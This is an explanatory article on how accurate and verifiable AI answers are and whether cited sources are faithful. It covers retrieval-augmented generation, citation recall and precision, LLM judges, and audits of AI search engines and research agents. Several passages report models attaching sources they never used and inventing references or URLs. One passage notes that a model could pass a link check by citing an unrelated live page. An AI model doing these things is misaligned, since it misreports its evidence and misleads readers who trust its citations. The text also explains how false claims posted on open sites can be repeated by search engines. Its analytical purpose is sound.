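# Accuracy and verifiability in AI answers, and whether cited sources are faithful

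## What it means to check an AI answer

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers a question by producing likely text one fragment at a time. People ask these models factual questions every day, on subjects from trivia to law and medicine, and some of the fluent answers are false. Developers have tried to make the models correct more often, and have also had them cite sources that readers can check. The first effort aims at *accuracy*, the share of a system's answers that are correct when compared with reference answers. The second aims at *verifiability*, how easily a person or a program can establish whether a particular answer is correct from what the system supplies. A system can be high in one and low in the other. Another problem is that a system can cite a source that played no part in producing the answer.

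Two imaginary systems answer "Kampala" when asked for the capital of Uganda. The first gives no sources and gets 95 of every 100 such questions right. The second gets 85 right and cites a document each time. A reader who knows the first system's record can be 95% confident in its answer, but has to look elsewhere to be more certain. The second system is less accurate, but its reader can open the cited document. If the document states that Kampala is the capital, and the reader has reason to trust it, the reader no longer has to rely on the system's record for this answer. For a reader who doesn't open the document, the first system's answer is more likely to be right.

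### Where the answer comes from

The system without sources answers from *parametric memory*, which is what a model can state from its trained weights without using a document. Training adjusts those weights, which are numbers, until the model predicts its training text well, so it can reproduce many facts from that text. The weights contain no stored sentence about Kampala that the system could show to a reader.

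The citing system uses *retrieval-augmented generation*, or RAG, which means fetching documents for a question and giving them to the model as context for its answer. The name comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and had a neural network turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Another network did the same for the question. The retriever picked the passages whose vectors best matched the question's vector, and the program joined each passage to the question and passed the pair to a language model. Where x is the question, z a passage and y an answer, the system scored the answer as

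p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

with the sum running over the top few passages. An answer scores well if the model finds it likely after reading passages that the retriever ranked highly. Many later systems do something plainer. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, for instance, describes a 2022 experiment that simply placed the retrieved text next to the question, which clearly raised the accuracy of smaller models.

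A model given documents still draws on its parametric memory. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on real Google queries, and it answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved passage contained the answer. A system that could only copy from passages would have scored zero. The two sources also mixed within a sentence. When the model wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*, it relied heavily on one passage for the start of the title and much less after that. The same language model without retrieval could complete the title once it had the opening words.

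A link in a commercial product may be even weaker evidence. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) warns that a production system may write a web address from parametric memory without having visited the page. This cannot happen when every citation must come from a fixed collection, like the Wikipedia passages of 2020.

### Grounds for accepting an answer

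A reader might accept "Kampala" as the capital of Uganda because the system has a good track record, because some evidence supports this answer, or because the reader knows what process produced it. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes intrinsic trust, which comes from a model's decision process, from extrinsic trust, which comes from evaluations and observed behaviour. Extrinsic trust is essentially trust in the evaluation. A score of 95 on a geography test is evidence for the Uganda answer only if the test questions were similar enough to the Uganda question.

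Any of these grounds can exist without the others. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time and has an AI adviser that is right 99.999% of the time. When unsure, that person does well to defer to the adviser, even with no evidence about the case at hand and no idea how the adviser works.

In their other example, an AI sorts images into 1,000 categories and is right only 10% of the time, but a person can always tell from its output whether it is right. Someone who scores 80% alone can accept the AI's correct answers and classify the other images unaided, which raises their expected score by two points, to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%.

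Someone can also know how a model produced an answer without being able to tell whether the answer is right. Fok and Weld mention a large linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Printing all its weights would show how it reached a prediction, but nobody could practically use them to check it. In the Uganda case, an engineer might prove that a model copied "Kampala" from a document without knowing whether the document is right.

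Verifiability concerns the evidence for an answer, and citations are only one way to supply it. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) takes the word from Wikipedia's content policy and defines it entirely through citations. Each statement must be fully supported by its citations, and each citation must support its statement. By that standard, ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which gave no in-line citations in March 2023, "trivially have low verifiability". The definition is too narrow for some answers. If a program reports that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check the answer without a source by tracing the path.

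### Support and faithfulness

*Citation support* means that the cited passage backs the statement that carries the citation. The standard test comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". In the paper's example, the passage says that George Harrison was born in February 1943 and that his first solo album was released in November 1968. It supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, even though the hearer has to do the subtraction. The test does not measure whether the passage is true, so if a document wrongly said "Entebbe is the capital of Uganda", the answer "Entebbe" would pass.

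*Citation faithfulness* is whether the model used the cited source in producing the statement. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) distinguished this from support, which they called "citation correctness". Other papers use similar terms for different things. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean support. *ProvenAI* (2026) scores "citation fidelity" by matching the titles of the cited documents against a list of expected titles, and separately scores whether the answer is correct and whether removing a document changes the answer or the citations. Readers of a published "faithfulness" figure therefore need to check what was measured.

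The Uganda question shows how the two properties combine. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) uses it in a sample prompt with a one-line document, "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." Varying the document and how the model reaches its answer gives four cases. In each, the model replies "Kampala" and cites the document.

| One-line document | How the model arrives at "Kampala" | Supported | Faithful |
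|---|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | It takes the name from the document. | Yes | Yes |
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | It produces the name from parametric memory and attaches the document because the two match. | Yes | No |
| Kampala is the largest city in Uganda. | It takes the name from the document, treating the largest city as the capital. | No | Yes |
| Kampala lies near Lake Victoria. | It produces the name from parametric memory and attaches the document because the word "Kampala" occurs in it. | No | No |

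The answer is correct in all four cases, so all four pass an accuracy test. Someone who reads the documents can tell which citations support the answer. But even a careful reader can't tell which of the two supported citations is faithful, because both cases have the same question, document, answer and citation, and differ only in the model's computation. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that auditing the output is not enough.

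In the supported but unfaithful case, which researchers call *post-rationalisation*, a model reaches an answer one way and then attaches a source or reason that did not produce it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) describes a model writing down an answer it already has, scanning the passages and attaching the one that fits. Experiments with planted text suggest that this happens in practice.

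The largest-city case is disputed. Wallat and colleagues would not count its citation as faithful, because their formal definition requires the document both to support the claim and to causally affect it. Judging these two properties separately helps identify the right fix. A model that reads a source and claims more than it supports needs a different fix from a model that cites a source it didn't use, and a definition that fails both for lack of support hides the difference.

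### Does faithfulness matter once there is support?

A post-rationalised citation does the reader no harm when the answer is correct and the cited document states it, but the same model may get later questions wrong. If Uganda moved its capital and someone updated the document, a model that reads its documents would change its answer, while one that answers from parametric memory would still reply "Kampala" and might well cite the updated document. Its earlier supported citations showed only that its memory had agreed with the documents until then.

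Faithfulness also matters for understanding why an error occurred. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish sources that corroborate an output from training sources that contributed to it. They argue that checking a statement against an outside collection does little to explain why the model generated it, which leaves developers with few ways to correct the model. A wrong answer of "Entebbe" might come from an outdated document, which should then be replaced, but if it came from the model's weights, replacing documents may not help.

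Fok and Weld make a serious case that, for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than its verifiability. They note that people often reach an answer by quick intuition and work out the justification afterwards. That justification misdescribes how they reached the answer, but it is still useful if it lets someone else check it. Fok and Weld also tallied earlier experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice. Explanations helped the pair outperform both the person alone and the AI alone in only five of the studies, and in all five the explanation let the person verify the answer. This fits their argument, though five is a small number and the tally stops in 2023.

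Worledge and colleagues take a similar position. They list question answering and fact checking among the uses that need only corroboration, and they observe that corroboration does not depend on the model. A fact sheet that gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres supports that answer whichever system produced it.

This view is right for someone who wants to know the capital of Uganda and opens the document. It works less well for readers who do not open the document or cannot judge it. Van Dort and Heuss worry most about communities that rely on AI for information and lack the expertise to assess its sources. A source can also support an answer and still be a poor source. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) points out that the usual checks compare the answer with the source but do not test whether the source suits the user's question.

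A model that writes its answer first and then attaches a matching document can also pass over retrieved documents that disagree. This hardly matters for a question such as the capital of a country, which one decent reference work can settle. But when a drug interaction is disputed, a reader learns little from one supporting paper out of five without some idea of what the other four contained.

### Auditing one answer and auditing a system

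A reader can audit a single answer by taking a statement and its source and judging whether the source supports it. The result applies only to that statement. Auditing a system involves drawing a sample of questions, grading the answers or the citations, and reporting a rate. Liu and colleagues did this for four search engines that wrote their own answers, putting 1,450 queries to each and having 34 people judge the responses. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those products date from early 2023, and the figures don't describe anything on sale now. A buyer could have used the rates to choose among the four engines, but a reader checking a particular sentence would have learned only that it had about an even chance of being fully supported.

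Faithfulness is mostly useful for auditing a system. Fok and Weld concede that explanations which expose a model's reasoning may help with debugging it or predicting how well it will generalise. The rate of citation support found in an audit applies to new questions only to the extent that the system handles them in the same way. An auditor who tested only questions about well-known capitals, where the model's memory and the documents nearly always agree, could find almost perfect citation support in a system that answered every question from memory and added citations afterwards. The auditor would learn very little about how that system would handle a document written after its training ended.

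## How citations are attached to answers and how their support is scored

A chatbot that searches the web produces a cited answer in several steps, each of which can introduce its own kind of error. *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence. A language model turns the user's question into several search queries, and a search engine returns the top few pages for each. The system summarizes those pages, and the model writes an answer from the summaries, attaching zero or more citations to each sentence. The product then displays the answer and its links.

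### Where errors enter

Suppose someone asks how many people live in Kampala. The best page, say a census report, may be missing from the search results because the search engine never indexed it or the site blocks automated visitors. The search may instead return an irrelevant passage, such as a hotel guide that mentions the city's crowds. Either way, the model has to rely on poor material or on what it learned in training, and its answer may look no different from a well-sourced one.

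A model that receives the right passage can still misread it, for instance by giving a metropolitan area's population as the city's. The order of the documents also seems to affect which ones models cite. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) gave models five documents for each biomedical question, and 81.8% of the citations went to the first two.

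A citation can also point to the right document but the wrong place in it. Yeginbergen and colleagues asked two small open models to follow every claim with the name of a document and an exact quotation from it, then compared the documents and quotations with reference annotations. They scored the matches using F1, which combines the share of the model's choices that were correct with the share of the correct choices that it found, on a scale of 0 to 100. With plain prompting on the biomedical questions, the model Qwen3-8B scored 58.1 for documents and 6.2 for quotations. The models often changed a few words when copying a passage. When the researchers substituted the closest matching passage from the named document, the quotation score rose to 24.2, about half the document score in the same run. A reader sent to the wrong part of a long report may take some time to find the evidence, or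 give up.

A model can invent a reference by writing a plausible title or web address for a source that does not exist. Other problems arise in how services display citations. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, found that nearly 40% of the sources listed by four Chinese services did not appear in the text of the answer. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 real questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and found that 8.8% of the responses had no citations. The share was highest for health questions, at 11.6%.

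### Citing while writing and citing after drafting

A system can add citations as it writes the answer, or it can draft the answer first and add them in a second pass. A model that cites while writing chooses each citation before the rest of the answer is written, whereas a second pass can compare the complete draft with all the evidence.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared the two approaches on four datasets, using the small open model Llama 3.1 8B for all but one method. ALCE and LongBench-Cite contain general questions with short and long documents respectively, REASONS contains sentences from scientific papers, and FEVER contains claims to fact-check. Each dataset has a list of reference citations. The study defines "citation correctness" as the harmonic mean of the share of the system's citations that are on the list and the share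 of the list that the system cited. A citation to a good page outside the list therefore counts as wrong. "Coverage" is the proportion of the reference citations that appear in the response.

The fairest comparison is between the two versions that added the same kind of retrieval and differed in when they cited.

| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing after drafting | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing after drafting |
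|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% |
| REASONS | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% |
| FEVER | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% |

Citing after drafting had higher coverage on all four datasets, by 28 points on ALCE and about one point on REASONS. It had higher correctness only on ALCE, by two points. The coverage figures are hard to interpret because the study defines coverage and recall in nearly the same words but reports very different values for them.

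Saxena and colleagues recommend citing after drafting as the default for high-stakes work, and citing while writing where precision matters most. Their evidence comes partly from tests of more elaborate methods. On ALCE, the elaborate method that cited after drafting reached 75% coverage and 42% correctness, compared with 37% and 21% for the one that cited while writing. But the two systems were designed separately, so they differed in more than the timing of citations. On FEVER, the elaborate method that cited while writing reached 94% correctness but covered only 27% of the reference citations. Two library staff also checked samples of the output by hand and judged that the sources backed every claim in 78% of the answers cited after drafting and 69% of those cited during writing.

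In most of the results, retrieval mattered more than whether citations were added during or after drafting. On FEVER, retrieval raised the correctness of citing while writing from 27% to 77%. One exception was ALCE, where citing after drafting scored 88% without retrieval and 34% with it. The 88% came with a perfect precision score, which no other method had on that dataset, and it looks like an artefact of the set-up.

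None of these scores can detect post-rationalisation, in which a model cites a source it did not use to produce the answer. This is a particular risk when a second pass adds the citations. Detecting it requires separate tests of whether the model used the sources it cites.

### Citation recall and precision

An auditor who has the answer and the cited pages can score support without a reference list. *Citation recall* is the number of statements that their citations fully support, divided by the number of statements that need support. *Citation precision* is the number of citations that support their statement, divided by the number of all citations. Take an imaginary answer with four statements and five cited pages:

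| Statement | Cited pages | Content of the pages |
|---|---|---|
| Kampala is the capital of Uganda. | A | A names Kampala as the capital. |
| The city lies near Lake Victoria. | B and C | B gives this location. C covers the lake's fisheries and never mentions Kampala. |
| Uganda became independent in 1962. | D | D gives this date. |
| Kampala is the largest city in East Africa. | E | E describes it as the largest city in Uganda. |

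All four statements need support and three have it, so recall is 3/4, or 0.75. Pages A, B and D support their statements and C and E do not, so precision is 3/5, or 0.60.

Either score is easy to raise alone. If the system stopped citing C and E, its precision would rise to 1.0, but the false claim about East Africa would remain without a source and recall would stay at 0.75. A system that attached every page it had found to every sentence would get the best recall those pages allow, but very low precision. A system could also improve both scores by saying less. Without its fourth statement, the answer above would have a recall of 1.0, and neither score would reflect the loss if that statement had been true and useful.

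The definitions leave scorers to decide which sentences need support (a greeting doesn't), how to divide a long sentence that makes two claims, and whether to count a statement as supported when two pages support it together but neither does alone. Scorers make these decisions differently, so recall figures from different studies are rarely comparable to within a few points.

The measures grew out of the "According to P, s" test of Rashkin and colleagues, which judges one statement at a time. Liu and colleagues used that kind of judgement to calculate rates for whole products. The two rates they reported for the search engines of early 2023 are recall and precision in the sense used here. Later that year, Gao, Yen and colleagues published the ALCE benchmark, which supplied shared questions and baseline methods. Researchers now treat its scoring procedure as standard. A scorer compares each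 sentence of the final text with the documents that sentence cites.

### Entailment models and LLM judges

Liu and colleagues had people make the comparisons. This becomes expensive when one audit needs tens of thousands of them, so most later studies use a program.

An *entailment model* is a classifier that predicts whether one text implies another, trained on many pairs of texts that people have labelled. For citations, it predicts whether the cited passage implies the statement. Some researchers instead measure how similar the two texts are by comparing their vectors. Mochizuki and colleagues prefer this for web answers, citing evidence that it worked better than entailment on summaries of long documents. But similar texts can contradict each other, as with "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and "Kampala is not the capital of Uganda", which share nearly all their words.

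The experiments of Yeginbergen and colleagues give another reason to doubt that similarity between a claim and its quotation is a good measure of citation quality. On general questions, the method that was best at finding the reference quotations scored 75.1 for quotations and 42.9 for similarity. Plain prompting of the model Gemma rarely found the right passage, scoring 12.4 for quotations, but it scored higher for similarity, at 63.6.

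An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted with the passage, the statement and grading instructions. It needs no special training and can apply a detailed rubric, such as one separating full from partial support. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists several known mistakes of LLM judges: they favour text from their own model, react to irrelevant features such as length, and grade the same item differently on different occasions.

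To estimate how often a judge errs, researchers have people label a sample and compare the labels. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of how well models back clinical claims with exact quotations, gives the complete counts for 70 pairs of claim and quotation. The judge and the first annotator sorted the pairs into full support, partial support and neither. They agreed on 64 pairs, or 91.4%. Some agreement would arise by chance, and a statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

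κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both had assigned their labels at random, keeping the same number of each. In this sample p_e is about 0.396, so κ = (0.914 − 0.396) / (1 − 0.396), or about 0.86. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no more than chance. The two human annotators had a kappa of 0.85 with each other, so the judge agreed with a person about as well as another person did.

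However, the judge gave the lower grade in all six of its disagreements with the first annotator and in all eight with the second. An audit that used this judge would probably understate support.

An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of the citations that support their statements and 20% of those that don't. If p is the true share of supporting citations, the judge's pass rate will be 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p), so a pass rate of 60% implies that p is about 57%. The correction only works if the error rates hold for the material under audit, and they can vary a lot. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) used a judge with web search, but no access to a case-law database, to decide whether references were real. The judge passed 57% of the legal citations, 34% of the academic ones and 27% of the medical ones. A web search can easily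 confirm that a case with a given name exists without confirming that the volume and page number belong to it.

Agreement between AI judges and human annotators also depends on the model and the annotator. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three commercial models agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of claims and with another, who labelled a different sample, on 90% to 95%. One of the three, GPT-5.2, flagged 12 claims as unsupported that the first annotator had accepted, which the study attributes to a stricter reading of overstatement. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), a person labelled 492 sentences from summaries. The best judge disagreed with those labels on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the benchmark, and the weakest, a small Llama model, disagreed on up to 29%. Agreement was comparatively high in *Verified Misguidance*, where the judge had kappas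 of 0.79 to 0.88 against the majority of three annotators. It was also high in *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), at 0.82, on the separate questions of whether a Chinese legal citation exists, whether the report states it accurately and whether it applies.

*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness* argues against relying on a vote among several judges, because judges that disagree are often applying different thresholds for what counts as support, and averaging those thresholds brings the score no closer to a known right answer. It proposes tying the score to a set of human-checked items and putting limits on the remaining error. This is sound practice for anyone publishing a support rate, though it takes more work than a vote.

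### Audits of search engines and research agents

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine commercial systems, including both search engines and *deep research agents*, which run many searches for one request and write a long report. The results are as of August 2025. There were 168 questions on debated topics, such as why alternative energy cannot replace fossil fuels, and 135 from specialists in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

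The evaluation used two grids for each answer, with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marked which sources each statement cited, and the other marked which sources supported it, according to an LLM judge. Citation accuracy, which is the same as citation precision, is the share of marks in the first grid that also appear in the second. The evaluation also counted the relevant statements that no listed source supported, whether or not the answer cited that source for the statement. This is more lenient than citation recall, which gives no credit for a supporting source unless the answer cites it for that statement.

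| System | Sources listed per answer | Citation accuracy | Relevant statements without support from any listed source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com Deep Research | 57.2 | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with web search | 13.5 | 31.4% | 58.9% |

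Citation accuracy was between 40% and 68% for the three ordinary search engines, You.com, Bing and Perplexity. For You.com and Perplexity, 23% to 47% of the relevant statements had no support. Listing more sources did not guarantee better support. You.com's agent listed three times as many sources as GPT-5's, but its share of unsupported statements was six times as high.

The extreme figures should be read with caution. Perplexity's agent wrote about 30 statements per answer, of which the judge classed about seven as relevant. If 97.5% of those relevant statements lacked support, a typical answer would contain almost no supported relevant statements. But a typical answer also had about six citations, more than half of them accurate, so nearly all the accurate citations would have to be on statements that the judge called irrelevant. The paper also gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3%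 in its table and 40.3% in its text.

The judge is another source of error. The audit used about 80,000 of its verdicts, and on 100 hand-checked comparisons its verdicts correlated moderately with the human labels (0.62). The default judge was GPT-5, which may have favoured answers from GPT-5, but the table offers little evidence of this because GPT-5 products came both first and last on citation accuracy. Judge error might change the exact ranking, but even a fair amount of it would not overturn the broad finding that many citations in 2025 did not support their statements.

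DeepTRACE left out the roughly 15% of pages that its software could not open. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch studied links that fail to open in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They requested every web address that ten models and agents had cited in answers to 100 research questions, and called an address non-resolving if it returned an error. They then looked for each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy, since the page had once existed, and as hallucinated if it did not.

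Between 5% and 18% of the addresses failed, and between 3% and 13% counted as hallucinated. The share of failures that were hallucinated differed by product. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of addresses failed, but about two thirds of those had led to pages that once existed. Four smaller sets of answers from OpenAI's search models had no stale links, so every failed address was apparently invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had the highest hallucination rate, 13.3%.

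Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models that do a single search, at 10.7% against 4.8%. This comparison depends heavily on Gemini, which supplied almost three quarters of the agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for the single-search models. Rao and colleagues also call their hallucination rates conservative lower bounds, which is doubtful because a real page that the archive never copied counts as hallucinated once it goes offline, and this raises the rate. The abstract gives a total of 53,090 addresses from these ten systems, but the counts in the paper's list of models add up to 23,269.

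A second set of answers, from three models from late 2025, contained 168,021 URLs across 32 academic fields. Overall, 8.2% of the URLs failed, with rates by field ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a failure rate of 17.4% in healthcare and medicine.

Dead links, unlike most citation errors, are easy to detect. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a short program that tests whether an address works, and let them correct their answers before finishing. Failures fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. The much smaller GPT-5 nano used the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had already flagged. A further 10% to 20% of addresses gave no clear result, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block automated requests. The test also checks only that a page exists, so a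 model can pass it by replacing an invented address with a live page unrelated to the statement.

These audits measure the final answer, which gives a developer little idea of what to repair. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) looked inside three open-source research systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among several agents, which are separate runs of a language model with their own instructions. Searchers condense pages, researchers write notes from what the searchers pass on, and an orchestrator assembles the report. An error in an early step can end up in the report.

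The method compares each agent's sentences with the material that agent received. A judge first looks for passages in that material that support the sentence. If they do not fully support it, the error is a hallucination. If they do, the judge discards the passages that came without citations and tests again. If the remaining passages do not fully support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material. The last check is whether the sentence carries the citations that came with its supporting passages, since the agent may have dropped some or all of them. The method traces a bad sentence in the final report to its origin by starting from the orchestrator and working backwards until it reaches an agent whose output does not follow from its input.

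On 20 research tasks, citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages, which would lower its recall even where the text was correct. Agents that handled one page at a time made few mistakes. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the extracts from single pages were faulty, compared with 70.8% of the sentences in the researchers' notes, which combine several pages.

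AI-Q's orchestrator made errors in only 30.9% of its sentences, but 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began there. Most of these were lost or incomplete citations, and about three in ten were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a small model throughout, 95% of the final errors were hallucinations, and a common one was a precise statistic cited to a page that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's strength matters more here than how the agents are arranged, but they did not test this by swapping models.

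Two fixes to AI-Q were tested on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes, which raised recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. The second, a one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information, had almost the same effect on recall. The standard errors on recall are three to four points, so a five-point gain is encouraging but far from certain. The judge adds to the uncertainty, since it matched the human verdict on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

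### Support is not truth

In September 2025 Lily Ray, a specialist in search-engine optimisation, asked Perplexity for the latest news in her field. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Search Is Eating Itself & The SEO Industry Is The Source*, Perplexity described a "Perspective" update to Google's ranking system that never happened. It cited two pages, both AI-generated posts on marketing agencies' blogs. If the posts described the update as Perplexity did, the answer would still score perfectly on citation recall and precision. If both posts had repeated the same invention, the second citation would add no independent evidence.

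Allaham and Diakopoulos estimated how often Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and ChatGPT cite AI-generated pages. They collected 26,266 different pages that the four engines cited in answers on politics, health and the environment, and extracted the text of 19,154. Pangram, a program that estimates whether a text is AI-generated, classed 3,056 of these pages (16%) as likely or highly likely to be so. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Very few of the pages classed this way were on the 25 most-cited websites. Nearly all came from sites that the engines cited only occasionally, whose publishers readers are least likely to know.

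The 16% figure depends on the detector, Pangram, which made no mistakes on 400 test texts, half of them written by people. On 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news, it missed 31%, assuming that all the articles were AI-generated. Allaham and Diakopoulos therefore treat 16% as a lower bound. If Pangram missed AI-generated pages at the same rate in their study and never flagged human writing as AI-generated, the true share would be about 23%, but pages on health or climate may be easier or harder to classify than the test articles.

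The choice of questions affects the measured rate at least as much. *RAG Collapse* (2026) used different prompts from Allaham and Diakopoulos and classed 38.9% of ChatGPT's references as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June, several times the rate they found for the same product. Its June figure was 45.8% for one type of prompt and 27.5% for the other.

*Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the summaries Google places above its search results cite AI-generated pages simply because the web is full of them. For questions on subjects such as health and money, the summaries cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even when the pages ranked equally high in the search. Much of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the retrieved results.

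When the concern is deliberate falsehood, it may be more useful to ask who can publish on the cited site than whether the page is AI-generated, since AI-generated pages can be accurate and human authors can be wrong or dishonest. Mochizuki and colleagues sorted the citations in 4,200 answers about Japanese and American politics by how hard it would be for an outsider to place text on the cited site. About 30% were to sites such as Reddit, X and personal blogs, where anyone who registers can post. Official party websites made up 60% to 65% of the citations in the Japanese answers and 25% to 45% in the American ones. Someone who wants an engine to repeat a false claim about a candidate can post it on an open site and wait for the search to find it. An answer that repeats the claim and links to the post would pass a test of citation support.

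## Whether more accurate systems are less verifiable

A single answer can be true but unsupported by its citations, or the reverse, but more accurate systems might still give better-supported answers overall. A system that finds the right page can both take the answer from it and cite it, so better retrieval should improve both accuracy and support. But a more capable model might rely more on its parametric memory, or add true details that its sources don't contain, which would make its answers correct more often but harder to check.

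Accuracy and verifiability trade off if a change that makes a system more accurate also makes its answers less well supported while everything else stays the same. A weaker possibility is that the two vary separately, so that knowing a system's accuracy is little help in predicting the quality of its citations. Researchers who train models to write checkable answers can test for a trade-off directly, and they call the accuracy lost through this training the legibility tax. Studies of finished products can rarely test for one, because companies change many things at once.

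### Oumi's study of Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries that Google places above its search results. Oumi, a startup that sells tools for building AI models, tested them at the request of the New York Times. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes the method. The questions came from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 short factual questions with reference answers. Oumi's software entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the text its citations pointed to. Google's links often lead to a particular fragment of a page. Oumi kept only the overviews in which every link led to a fragment and Oumi could find all the fragments.

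GPT-5 then judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the fragments supported each claim. The February 2026 run, when Gemini 3 was writing the overviews, gave these results:

| Overview | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
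| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The 52% is easy to misread because an overview counts as correct if it answers the question, but counts as fully supported only if the sources back every claim in it. For example, an overview would fall in the middle row if it named Kampala as Uganda's capital and cited a page confirming this, but added an unsupported population figure. A reader could still check the answer to their question.

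The overviews contained about three claims each, and the fragments supported 67% of all claims. Webb's breakdown implies that they supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones. So within this one version of the product, accuracy and support were somewhat correlated.

The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, describes two of the wrong answers. Asked when Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google replied that there was no record of his induction, but it linked to the organisation's website, which listed him. Anyone who followed the link could have caught the mistake. Google also said that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in May 1986. It cited a Facebook post that gave no opening date, a travel blog that was vague about it and a Wikipedia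 page that gave both years, which would have left a careful reader unsure.

### From Gemini 2 to Gemini 3

Oumi had run the same test in October 2025, when Gemini 2 was writing the overviews for the hardest questions. Both runs produced usable overviews for 158 of the questions, which allows a comparison on the same material:

| Share of the 158 overviews | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 94% |
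| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 matched overviews, including the incorrect ones. In Oumi's diagram, 52 and 37 add up to 89, and 38 and 56 add up to 94, which are the percentages of overviews that were correct. As shares of the correct overviews alone, the figures would be about 42% and 60%. The Star and The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* both give the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, while Sims's *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* gives them as shares of searches.

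Sims is closer on this point, but the figures don't describe the 4,326 searches mentioned in the same articles, although the articles' accuracy figures of 85% and 91% do come from the larger runs. The mistake slightly understates how often correct answers contained something unsupported, but it doesn't affect the direction of the change.

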